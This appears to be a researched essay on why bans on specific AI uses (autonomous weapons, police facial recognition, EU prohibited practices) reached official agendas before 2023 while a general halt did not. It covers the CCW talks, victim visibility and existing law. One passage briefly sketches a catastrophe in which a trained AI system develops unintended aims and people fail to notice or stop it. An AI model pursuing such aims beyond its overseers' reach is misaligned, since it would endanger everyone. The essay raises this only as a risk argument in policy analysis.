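# Why bans on particular uses of AI were politically thinkable before 2023 when a halt to AI in general was not

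## What was proposed before 2023, and when does a ban count as politically thinkable?

Calls to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) began before chatbots made the technology familiar. In the decade before 2023, diplomats in Geneva discussed whether to ban weapons that choose their own targets, and several American cities banned their police from using facial recognition software. In 2021 the European Commission drafted a law that would ban a short list of AI practices across the European Union. In the same years a few writers proposed, in essays and on internet forums, that people should stop developing AI, or at least develop it more slowly. Almost nobody in office had to accept or reject these proposals.

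There are several possible reasons why proposals to ban particular uses of AI reached parliaments and the UN when the proposal to halt AI in general did not. People could picture the victims of a killer robot, lawyers could extend existing laws, campaigners could copy earlier weapons bans, and giving up a single use of AI is a small sacrifice. Any of these might explain why officials discussed a ban without explaining why they did or didn't adopt it.

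A narrow restraint is a ban, moratorium or refusal aimed at one use or type of AI. An example is a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. An army that gave up such weapons could still use AI to plan its supply routes or read satellite pictures. A general halt is a stop, pause or deliberate slowing of AI development as a whole, or of its most capable systems. The best-known call for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The computer scientist Bill Joy had already argued in 2000 for giving up whole lines of research, including work on intelligent robots.

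The line between a narrow restraint and a general halt can blur. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, counted as "slowing down" less AI progress in general, a shift of effort away from riskier work, and a halt to whole categories of work until people can be confident of their safety (Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*). Deliberately reducing funding for the entire field is plainly a general halt. Halting a category of work could be narrow, as with face recognition, or general. A halt to the largest general models would formally cover only one type of system, but it would be a general restraint because a great many products depend on those models.

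### The marks of a thinkable proposal

A proposal is politically thinkable when established organisations sponsor it, it is on an official agenda and officials must answer it, whether or not anyone adopts it. Outsiders can check all three conditions. The sponsor should have existed before the issue did and have staff and access to governments. The agenda item may be a numbered bill, a motion before a council or a line in the programme of a UN meeting. The answer may be a vote, a speech or a written position, even if it is a refusal. A draft text is good further evidence, but a proposal can be thinkable before one exists. States had been discussing autonomous weapons for five years when campaigners set out the elements of a treaty in 2019.

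None of these marks means much on its own. A legislator can introduce a bill that no colleague reads, and a famous scientist can be in the newspapers for a week without any minister having to respond. Public attention is not a reliable substitute either. Signé's review of research on agendas in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Schiff of AI and the US Congress. The study found that attention to AI on social media shifted what legislators attended to only when people were discussing the economics of AI, not its ethics.

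The sponsor of a proposal can affect whether others take it up. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as gatekeepers, established organisations whose choice of issues determines which ones others pursue. Negotiations on rules followed when the two took up small arms, but not for depleted uranium, which they neglected. This is a correlation, and gatekeepers may simply be good at picking issues that would have succeeded anyway. Even so, a gatekeeper's backing is informative about a proposal's prospects.

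A ban can be politically thinkable without being adopted. The proposal to ban autonomous weapons has had sponsors, an agenda item and official replies since 2014, but at the end of 2026 there is still no treaty. Opposition from the United States and Russia largely explains this, but both countries attended the discussions, so their opposition cannot explain why the proposal got a hearing.

Political thinkability resembles the Overton window but is a looser test. The window is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, which describes it as the range of policies a politician can support without putting re-election at risk. Overton himself called it "the window of political possibilities" and had in mind the laws a legislature could actually pass. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, lists the United States, Russia,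 Britain, India and Israel as opponents of any binding limits on autonomous weapons. A treaty was therefore outside the window in those five countries, but it was still politically thinkable, since their officials had to keep explaining why they opposed it.

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a fuller account in 1984. He pictured policy ideas floating in a kind of primeval soup, where most of them fade. In a passage reproduced on the University of Utah page *Garbage Can*, he describes how people make speeches, introduce bills, revise them after the first reactions and propose them again, a process he called "softening up". Cochrane's training material on political analysis lists what Kingdon thought the surviving ideas had in common: they are technically feasible, fit dominant values and the national mood, and look acceptable given the likely limits on money and political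 support.

Kingdon's conditions are meant to explain why an idea survives, while the marks above only show that it has. The conditions also fit the cases imperfectly. A ban is presumably feasible if negotiators can define what it covers and inspectors can tell whether a state is complying. A ban on autonomous weapons does badly on both counts. Rosert and Sauer point out that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees, and that an autonomous system may look the same from the outside as a remotely operated one. States still put the subject on the agenda, so doubtful feasibility did not prevent discussion of the ban, though it may well have made the ban harder to adopt.

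Later scholars have added that difference to Kingdon's scheme. Signé reports a 2015 model by Herweg and colleagues with two windows. In the agenda window, advocates join a problem to a proposed solution. In the decision window, they need a majority or a coalition, and anyone with a veto can stop them. Øvald, in a 2024 revision that Signé also describes, argues that the agenda window produces only a commitment to do something, and that a different group of people then bargains over what to do. Øvald's account fits what happened to autonomous weapons in Geneva reasonably well.

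### How the CCW works

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. A framework convention holds the general rules, and separate protocols each deal with one kind of weapon or hazard. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists five protocols in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, on subjects from fragments that X-rays cannot detect to explosives left behind after a war. Under Article 8, any member state may propose a further protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover.

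This design makes it fairly easy to bring up a new weapon. The member states meet anyway and review the convention every five years, so nobody has to found an institution or persuade states that weapons law is a proper subject for diplomacy. Member states took up autonomous weapons this way, holding informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then setting up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. For years they instructed the group only to discuss the subject and report back. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, in which it reaffirmed that international humanitarian law, the law limiting how wars may be fought and with what weapons, applies to autonomous weapons.

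Adopting a protocol is much harder, because the CCW works by consensus. Any one of the 128 member states can block a text by objecting, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Rosert and Sauer note that consensus is a tradition the convention does not strictly require, so in theory the members could vote. The members have not done so on autonomous weapons.

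The review conference of November 2026 shows how the procedure works. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. According to JURIST, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the last days. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which few people in the room could explain. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate"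 and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. The states adopted a plan to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of the detail comes from informal conversations, but the outcome is not in dispute. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, while the Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward.

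The consensus rule also makes a place on the agenda weaker evidence of support for a ban, because a government that can veto the result loses little by letting the talks go on. In December 2021, when the experts' talks ended with no clear objective for the next round, the American representative called the outcome "a dream mandate" for everyone, because it ruled nothing out. Years of CCW meetings therefore show that opponents of a ban could tolerate discussing it, but are little evidence of how close they were to agreeing. Even that tolerance has limits, as Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda itself on the opening day of the 2026 conference. A ban is still possible under the consensus rule, since CCW members agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons in 1995.

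### Where the proposals stood at the end of 2022

The table applies the marks to five narrow restraints and a general halt.

| Proposal | Established sponsor | Official agenda or text | Official answer | In force? | Thinkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Human Rights Watch and allies | CCW talks since 2014 | States on record for and against | No | Yes |
| Ban on police facial recognition | American Civil Liberties Union and others | City ordinances; bill in US Congress, 2020 | Council votes | In some cities | Yes |
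| Prohibited practices in the EU's draft AI Act | European Commission | Article 5 of the 2021 draft | Member states' joint position, December 2022 | No | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Britain, France and the United States | Working paper at a 2022 treaty conference | Pledges by the same three states | As national policy | Partly |
| Moratorium on sentient AI | None known | None known | None known | No | No |
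| General halt | None known | None known | None known | No | No |

Support for a ban on autonomous weapons is harder to count than the table suggests. Rosert and Sauer put it at 30 CCW members in the spring of 2020. Late in 2021, Kahn quoted an Amnesty International adviser who spoke of "60-odd" countries, though the African Union's 55 members would make up nearly all of that total. Some of the support was also weak. China backed a binding agreement but defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that the agreement would not have covered much of the equipment China was developing. The ban still counts as politically thinkable, because dozens of governments had taken positions on it by either count.

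The nuclear case does not fit the marks well. Three nuclear powers declared at the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that humans would stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They adopted this restraint on themselves as policy largely without a campaign to push them, and with very little of the public argument that surrounded autonomous weapons. The pledge left them free to use AI in early warning or planning.

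The row on sentient AI is the hardest to explain by a simple contrast between narrow bans and a general halt. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium on building machines that could suffer. The proposal was narrow and would have left nearly all commercial AI alone. It got no further with governments than a general halt did, so narrowness cannot be the whole reason that officials take up a proposal.

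No bill, resolution or official agenda item from before 2023 is known to have sought a general halt to AI. The table's entry is "none known" because nobody has searched parliamentary records thoroughly enough to rule one out, and a forgotten motion in some legislature would not be very surprising. A proposal with a serious sponsor would be harder to miss. The best testimony on sponsors comes from Grace, who wrote on 22 December 2022 that even among people who feared extinction from AI, plans to slow it down had been "dismissed and ignored". She cautioned that she saw a large community through a "one-person window" and that things might be different in Washington. She also noted that people discussed related ideas under other names, such as steering research towards safer work. Her impression is still useful because it concerns the group with the strongest motive to ask for a halt, and if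 that group was not asking, officials had no request to respond to.

Two official acts came closer to a general halt than anything in the table's last row. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until governments had safeguards in place. Her proposal covered far more than one application, but it depended on how a system affects people's rights, and it would have let researchers continue building more capable systems. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train AI. The US was deliberately trying to slow AI development and had the means to do so, but it targeted only a rival country, and American laboratories could still buy as many chips as they could afford.

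## Who could be shown to be harmed?

Most of the restraints that governments considered before 2023 were meant to protect an identifiable kind of victim, such as a civilian shot by a machine or a man held in a police cell because software had mistaken his face for someone else's. Nobody could point to a person a general halt would have saved. This may explain why only the narrower restraints were politically thinkable. Political scientists had a theory of that kind well before anyone campaigned against killer robots.

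In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied campaigns that crossed national borders, from the movement against slavery to the defence of tropical forests. The issues that activists had organised around most effectively most often involved either bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain leads back to someone responsible, or legal equality of opportunity, as in the campaign for women's votes. Drawing on this literature, Bob's *New Human Rights Issues* (2009) similarly reports that victims who win support abroad have usually suffered death, torture or discrimination, and that the culprit is usually a state.

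The causal chain from a landmine to its victim is short, since a soldier buries it and a farmer steps on it. A forest is lost through thousands of ordinary decisions, so environmental campaigners had to find a powerful body to blame, such as a development bank that paid for roads.

Weapons fit the condition about bodily harm, and discriminatory algorithms fit the one about equal opportunity. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The program would have denied applicants a chance that the law promises them, though it injured nobody. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to examine software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45 per cent of black people and 23 per cent of white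 people as higher risk. Its maker replied that a given score was equally accurate for both groups.

Keck and Sikkink mostly studied campaigns that had formed, which makes it hard to know how many issues with the same features attracted no campaign. Bob gives the example of the Dalits, the people once called Untouchables. International human rights organisations long neglected them, though there are about 160 million in India alone and the discrimination against them is obvious. Harm of the right kind may help a campaign, but it doesn't guarantee that one will form.

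### Do people care more about a victim they can identify?

One possible reason for the pattern is the identifiable victim effect, the supposed tendency of people to respond more strongly to a particular person in trouble than to a statistic. The best-known evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). In its first study, an experimenter paid 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey. Each person then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and a short description of a little girl, while others gave facts about starvation in Africa.

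People gave the girl $2.83 on average and the statistical victims $1.17. Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about this tendency. They gave more consistently, but only because they gave less to the girl: she received $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. Across the whole study, identification had a partial eta squared of .06, meaning it accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in gifts after allowing for the lesson.

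The letters differed in other ways too. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that the girl's letter had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help her, while the other letter was a bulleted list covering adults as well as children. An earlier experiment, in Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), avoided this problem by asking for donations to build a house for a needy family. Some people were told that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would do so later. People gave more when the charity had already chosen, even though nobody learned which family it was.

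Estimates of the effect have shrunk as studies have become larger. A meta-analysis of 41 comparisons, from research up to 2015, found an average correlation of .05 between identification and helping, which explains about a quarter of one per cent of the variation. The correlation was .10 for a single victim and slightly negative for identified groups. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the same studies, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and arrived at .002. They also ran their own version of the experiment with the girl. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists that attempt as a failure, with a partial eta squared of .000 and a confidence interval that ends at .003.

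Other large studies had similar results. Hart and colleagues ran two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 Americans, and found no significant difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many. In *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (2023), Vu, Molho and colleagues had 3,671 people make choices that determined how much money went to a real child. When participants knew what their choice would do for the child, they were no more generous to one whose name, age and photograph they had seen. Telling them that the researchers had already picked the child, the minimal form of identification that had increased giving in 2003, did not make them more generous either.

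Identifying a victim may still affect people's emotions. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that identifying a child made people report stronger feelings but did not make them more willing to donate. After newspapers printed the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who drowned in 2015, people who had been unmoved by the war's death toll suddenly appeared to care about it, though this wore off fairly quickly.

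These experiments are very weak evidence about why some bans reach an official agenda. The original finding was about whether a student would donate another dollar or two, which is very different from how Human Rights Watch or a foreign ministry chooses its causes. When researchers asked about policies instead of donations, some found the reverse. Hart and colleagues describe studies by Iyengar in which Americans were more supportive of welfare after seeing statistics about poverty than after hearing about one poor person. In another study, readers supported climate policy more when the news story was about many polar bears than when it was about one. In Hart and colleagues' own first experiment, which also measured support for policies, the number of victims made no difference.

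Victims can still help a campaign whether or not the public sympathizes with them. An injured person can sue or testify, and a hospital can count its patients. This evidence makes the problem harder for a government to deny.

### How campaigners made landmine victims visible

The campaign against anti-personnel mines made good use of such evidence, but the existence of victims cannot explain why it started when it did. People had been losing legs to mines for decades when the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992. Rosert and Sauer describe how critics called mines barbarous and cowardly when armies introduced them in the nineteenth century, but gradually came to accept them as legal, defensive and militarily useful.

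Doctors and aid workers had recently begun to count the people injured by mines. In 1991 two surgeons who had worked for the Red Cross, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, published an analysis of 757 mine patients from two war hospitals. They found that people who stepped on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg at once and needed surgical amputation afterwards. People who had picked a mine up had severe injuries to the hands and face. In the same year Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb. According to Rosert and Sauer, such reports showed for the first time how extensive and geographically widespread the problem was. The campaigners then used photographs to show individual victims and tell their stories alongside the figures.

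Rosert and Sauer, citing a 1998 article by De Larrinaga and Sjolander, say that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". Campaigners had a legal reason to do this. The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, so a weapon that maimed mostly soldiers would have been harder to condemn on that ground.

The criticism may be too strong as a general statement, because the share of civilians depends on when and where one counts. Mines hurt many soldiers during a war, but those left in the ground afterwards hurt whoever farms there. *Landmine Monitor*, which the campaign itself has published since 1999, has in most years put civilians at around 70 per cent or more of the casualties whose status was known, though it also counts people hurt by other leftover explosives. Whatever the share, there were real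 injuries, and the campaigners chose which ones to show the public.

### Error rates and a wrongful arrest

With facial recognition, the public saw measurements before it heard of any victim. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by sex and by a dermatological scale of skin type. The table gives the percentage of faces each program got wrong. The last column comes from a repeat test that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published in 2019.

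| Program | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

The police do not need software to guess a suspect's sex, so these figures were only indirect evidence about software that identifies people. Better evidence came at the end of 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

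In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) involved legislators personally by using Amazon's software to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting of 80 per cent, which the company considered too low for police work. This was a fair objection to the number of false matches, but police forces could have used the default setting too.

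The public learned of a named victim of facial recognition in 2020. That January, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They suspected him of stealing watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in 2018. Facial recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's security camera to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A security contractor who had not been there during the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. The *New York Times* reported the case in June 2020 as possibly the first known of its kind. Police had arrested two other black men, Michael Oliver and Nijeer Parks, after false matches in 2019, but those cases became public later.

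The Williams case met both of Keck and Sikkink's conditions, since the police had physically detained him and the technology was known to make more mistakes with black faces. The causal chain was short, though it ran through a detective and a contractor who could each have stopped it. In July 2021 Williams testified before a committee of the House of Representatives.

But Williams's arrest cannot explain how the bans began. San Francisco banned in May 2019 the use of facial recognition by its own agencies, eight months before he was arrested and more than a year before the public heard about it. The city debated and adopted its ban because of error rates and a general dislike of surveillance. Williams's story probably helped later campaigns, but no one has measured by how much, and it came out during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which were also building support for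 bans.

An argument for a ban based on error rates also weakens as engineers reduce the errors. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent between the two tests. Someone who objected only to unequal errors would have had little reason to ban a program that no longer made them. Opponents of police facial recognition therefore also argued that accurate software might be worse, because it would let the police follow anyone.

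The same difficulty arises when the victim is dead. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The victim was identifiable and the car had directly caused her death. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, but no campaign comparable to the one against autonomous weapons followed.

This is probably because the industry could promise self-driving cars that would eventually kill fewer people than human drivers do, and a ban would have meant not saving those lives.

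### A campaign that began without victims

Autonomous weapons are the hardest case for an explanation based on victims. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, call the campaign against them a puzzle for existing theory. Cluster munitions, by their account, have killed tens of thousands of civilians since the 1990s. By contrast, when activists launched the campaign against killer robots in London in April 2013, armies had yet to fully develop or use such weapons, and there was no group of victims. Respected humanitarians were even suggesting that robots might spare civilians by making fewer mistakes than soldiers. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think the careers and connections of professional campaigners mainly explain the campaign.

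Any victims of autonomous weapons would also be hard to recognise. Mines take off legs and blinding lasers destroy eyes, and Rosert and Sauer regard these characteristic injuries as critical in justifying the bans on both weapons. But almost any weapon could operate autonomously, and a bullet wound looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Newspapers had no real pictures, so they illustrated articles about killer robots with the Terminator, which allowed opponents of a ban to dismiss the discussion as premature.

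The first plausible victims of autonomous weapons were in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to the government had used drones against retreating troops in 2020, and that these drones could attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target or that anyone had died in this way. By then, states had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for almost seven years.

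A defender of the theory can reply that it is enough for everyone to be able to picture the kind of victim, such as a civilian shot by a machine. Campaigners tried to help people picture this. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic imagined a mother running after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand the scene, while a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones murder students.

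Blinding lasers are the best evidence for this reply. Campaigners against them also lacked a large group of victims to point to, but Rosert and Sauer note that people could easily imagine blindness even though the weapon was unfamiliar. States banned those lasers before any army had put them into regular use. A clearly described victim therefore seems to be enough to get a ban discussed, and in at least one case helped get it adopted.

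The psychological experiments do not support the reply, however. People gave less to a family that the charity had not yet selected, and a civilian whom a robot may one day shoot is likewise not yet identified. The original experiments therefore suggest that such a civilian would arouse rather weak sympathy, while the replications suggest that identification does not matter.

A more serious problem is that this version of the theory rules out very little, because one can imagine a typical victim of almost any technology. A patient dying of a virus that someone designed with the help of AI is no harder to picture than the mother in *Losing Humanity*. If a proposal needed only a describable victim to be politically thinkable, a general halt would have been thinkable too.

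The mother does have two advantages over the patient. Armies already have a legal duty to spare people like her, and a ban on one type of weapon would address the threat to her. Responsibility is less clear. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that nobody might be accountable when a machine kills unlawfully, which is a good argument for a ban but means that the harm may not be traceable to a culprit.

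The need to show victims does help explain the case of Metzinger's proposed moratorium on machines that could suffer, which narrowness could not explain. The victims would have been the machines, and he could not show that such machines existed or, if someone built them, that they were in pain.

### When the victim is everyone

The victims of a general AI catastrophe would be everybody, rather than a vulnerable group. The harm is in the future and may never happen. When Grace and her colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. The causal chain is also long. A company has to train a system, the system has to turn out to have aims that nobody intended, and people have to fail to notice or stop it before anyone gets hurt. Each step can be disputed, and the people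 who trained the system would be among the victims.

Psychological research does not clearly show whether a threat to eight billion people would move people less or more than a threat to a few. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found a negative effect of the size of the group in need. But Small and colleagues also describe research in which people respond to proportions more than to absolute numbers, so that ten deaths in a village of 200 cause more concern than ten in a country of millions. They suggest that a single identified victim may move people partly because she makes up her entire reference group. By that reasoning, extinction should move people a great deal, because it would also kill everyone in the group.

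Governments can act on a threat even when its victims are diffuse, as they did with climate change. In the early 1990s the victims of climate change were also mostly in the future, and the causal chain ran through nearly every factory and car in the world, yet governments signed a UN convention on it in 1992. They had decades of measurements of carbon dioxide in the air and a scientific panel they had set up to assess the danger. Before 2023, people who feared an AI catastrophe had no comparable measurements or panel.

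Visible victims do explain fairly well why campaigns opposed particular uses of AI. AI had already harmed people by 2022, but each of them was the victim of a particular use. Williams's arrest was a reason to stop the police from using facial recognition, and Herzberg's death was a reason to stop testing self-driving cars on public roads. Neither gave anyone much reason to stop a laboratory from training a larger language model. The same is true of the later lawsuits over chatbots, in which families mostly ask for damages and safer products. Campaigners who start from an injured person usually ask for a remedy that would have protected that person, and for the victims known before 2023 that remedy was nearly always much narrower than a halt to AI.

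## What existing law could a narrow ban build on?

Armies already have to avoid attacking civilians, and American police already need good grounds to arrest someone. People who wanted to ban autonomous weapons or police facial recognition could therefore argue that governments had long accepted the underlying rule and only had to apply it to a new technology. In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, a study of the landmine campaign, the political scientist Richard Price (1998) called this kind of argument grafting. He argued that people accept a new prohibition more easily when campaigners attach it to one they already accept. Campaigners do this deliberately, but they can only use the rules they happen to inherit.

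The landmine campaigners grafted their ban onto the principle of distinction by emphasizing civilian victims. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, describe how a later campaign built on the landmine ban by comparing unexploded cluster bomblets to mines. Grafting is easy to find after a campaign has succeeded, because almost any new rule resembles some old one. It can explain why a general halt was not politically thinkable only if supporters of a halt had no comparable rule to build on.

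### The laws of war

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the protocol, but most of its rules on attacks still bind the country as customary law, the practices that states follow because they consider them obligatory.

| Rule | What it requires | How it bears on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary suffering | Armies may not use weapons that injure combatants more than their military purpose requires | Hardly at all, since the bullet or missile causes the injury, whoever or whatever aims it |
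| Distinction | Attackers must separate combatants from civilians, and may not use weapons that they cannot aim at a military target | The software may mistake civilians for combatants |
| Proportionality | Attackers must hold back if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage | The software would have to weigh one against the other as the situation changes |
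| Weapons review (Article 36) | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances | Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result |

The principle of unnecessary suffering had worked well against blinding lasers but was of little use against autonomous weapons, so campaigners concentrated on distinction and proportionality. Human Rights Watch (2016) expanded on its earlier example of the children with toy guns. It argued that recognising a civilian, or an enemy who is trying to surrender, depends on clues to intention such as tone of voice and posture, and that a programmer would have to anticipate them all.

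Proportionality may be harder still. The usual legal test is whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack, and the answer can change within minutes. A bridge may be worth destroying while an enemy column is approaching it but not an hour later, when a bus is crossing. A commander could weigh this before releasing the weapon, but would then be relying on the manufacturer's predictions about situations nobody had yet seen.

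Human Rights Watch also gave legal reasons to worry that nobody would be accountable. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a machine has no intentions. Its commander might not have ordered the attack or been able to foresee it, and American law largely protects military manufacturers from lawsuits. Some opponents of a ban replied that it would be wrong to give up a real reduction in battlefield deaths just so there was always a person to blame.

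Opponents of a ban also relied on existing law. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, military lawyers at the US Naval War College, used the same rules to argue that a ban was unnecessary. They distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that someone uses unlawfully, as when a soldier murders a civilian with a rifle. If nobody could direct an autonomous weapon at a military target, customary law would already prohibit it. Other autonomous weapons would be legal in some settings and illegal in others. They also thought a ban premature, because no such weapon had moved beyond the design stage, and worried that it might rule out machines that would harm fewer civilians than existing weapons do.

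Human Rights Watch answered with the history of cluster munitions. Supporters of these weapons had argued that an army could lawfully drop them on an isolated target in a desert, but armies later used them in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is a reasonable argument against trusting a rule that depends on where a weapon is used, though it rests on only one kind of weapon.

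A narrow ban could also build on the Martens Clause, under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Human Rights Watch thought the clause applied because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Critics regarded it as a fallback for gaps in the law, which they thought were rare.

### What if a machine could tell civilians apart?

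Some supporters of a ban recognise a weakness in the argument from distinction. If the objection to autonomous weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from combatants, a machine that learned to do so would become acceptable. Rosert and Sauer agree that current and foreseeable software cannot make the distinction, and consider a breakthrough unlikely but not impossible. They point out that opponents of a ban already use this possibility to draw campaigners into speculative debates about future technology. Even without a breakthrough, an argument about civilians may only justify limits on where armies use the weapons, such as confining them to the high seas. The argument also suggests there is nothing wrong with letting a machine kill soldiers.

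Rosert and Sauer would base the case on human dignity instead. In their view, a machine that selects and kills a person doesn't understand what taking a life means, and reduces that person to a data point. This applies to soldiers as well as civilians, and better software would not change it. They conclude that humans must always make the life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. Dignity also has some legal standing. It appears in the preambles of the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the first article of Germany's constitution declares it inviolable.

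Rosert and Sauer argue that a killing is arbitrary when nobody intended it, even though the victim is equally dead whoever made the decision. They add that a society in which nobody has to bear the burden of killing may lose touch with humanitarian norms. They cite surveys in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. These figures show that the weapons are unpopular, but not that concern for dignity is the reason.

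Dignity is a vague concept, though so are "civilian" and "proportionality". A more practical difficulty is that dignity belongs mainly to human rights law, while the CCW deals with the laws of war. When the experts in Geneva drafted ten possible guiding principles in August 2018, five were legal and none mentioned dignity. An opponent can also point out that a landmine kills without anyone choosing its victim, and ask what makes software worse. Still, the argument has had some influence. In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and gave ethical as well as legal reasons.

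Humanitarian law therefore did more to get the proposal onto the agenda than to turn it into a treaty. Governments could oppose a ban without rejecting the rules about civilians by arguing, as the United States often did, that the existing rules were good enough.

### Discrimination, searches and faceprints

Opponents of facial recognition could draw on several bodies of domestic law, though none clearly prohibited the technology. One was the American law of disparate impact, which covers practices that are neutral in form but burden a protected group, such as a race or sex, more than others. The Supreme Court recognised the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power, in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or certain test results for its better jobs. Only 12 per cent of black men in the state had finished high school, compared with 34 per cent of white men, and the company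 could not show that the requirements were related to doing the work well. The Court ruled the requirements unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

Software that runs the same procedure on every photograph but falsely matches black faces more often seems to fit this description well. But *Griggs* interpreted an employment statute, and in 1976 the Court held that the Constitution itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. A man arrested after a false match probably could not win a lawsuit just by showing that the software made more mistakes with people of his race. Disparate impact was more useful to campaigners as an argument for new laws than as grounds for a lawsuit. In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority.

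The law on searches also offered a possible basis for a ban. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but traditionally it does not protect what anybody in the street can see, including a person's face. The Supreme Court has qualified this rule. In *United States v. Jones* (2012) it held that the FBI had carried out a search by attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and following it for 28 days. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it required police to get a warrant for a long record of where someone's phone had been. These rulings made it plausible that following people by their faces was also a search, but neither established it. In 2021 an appeals court allowed federal agents to watch a man's house for 18 months, without a warrant, through cameras on nearby utility poles, though the judges expressed unease about where such surveillance might lead.

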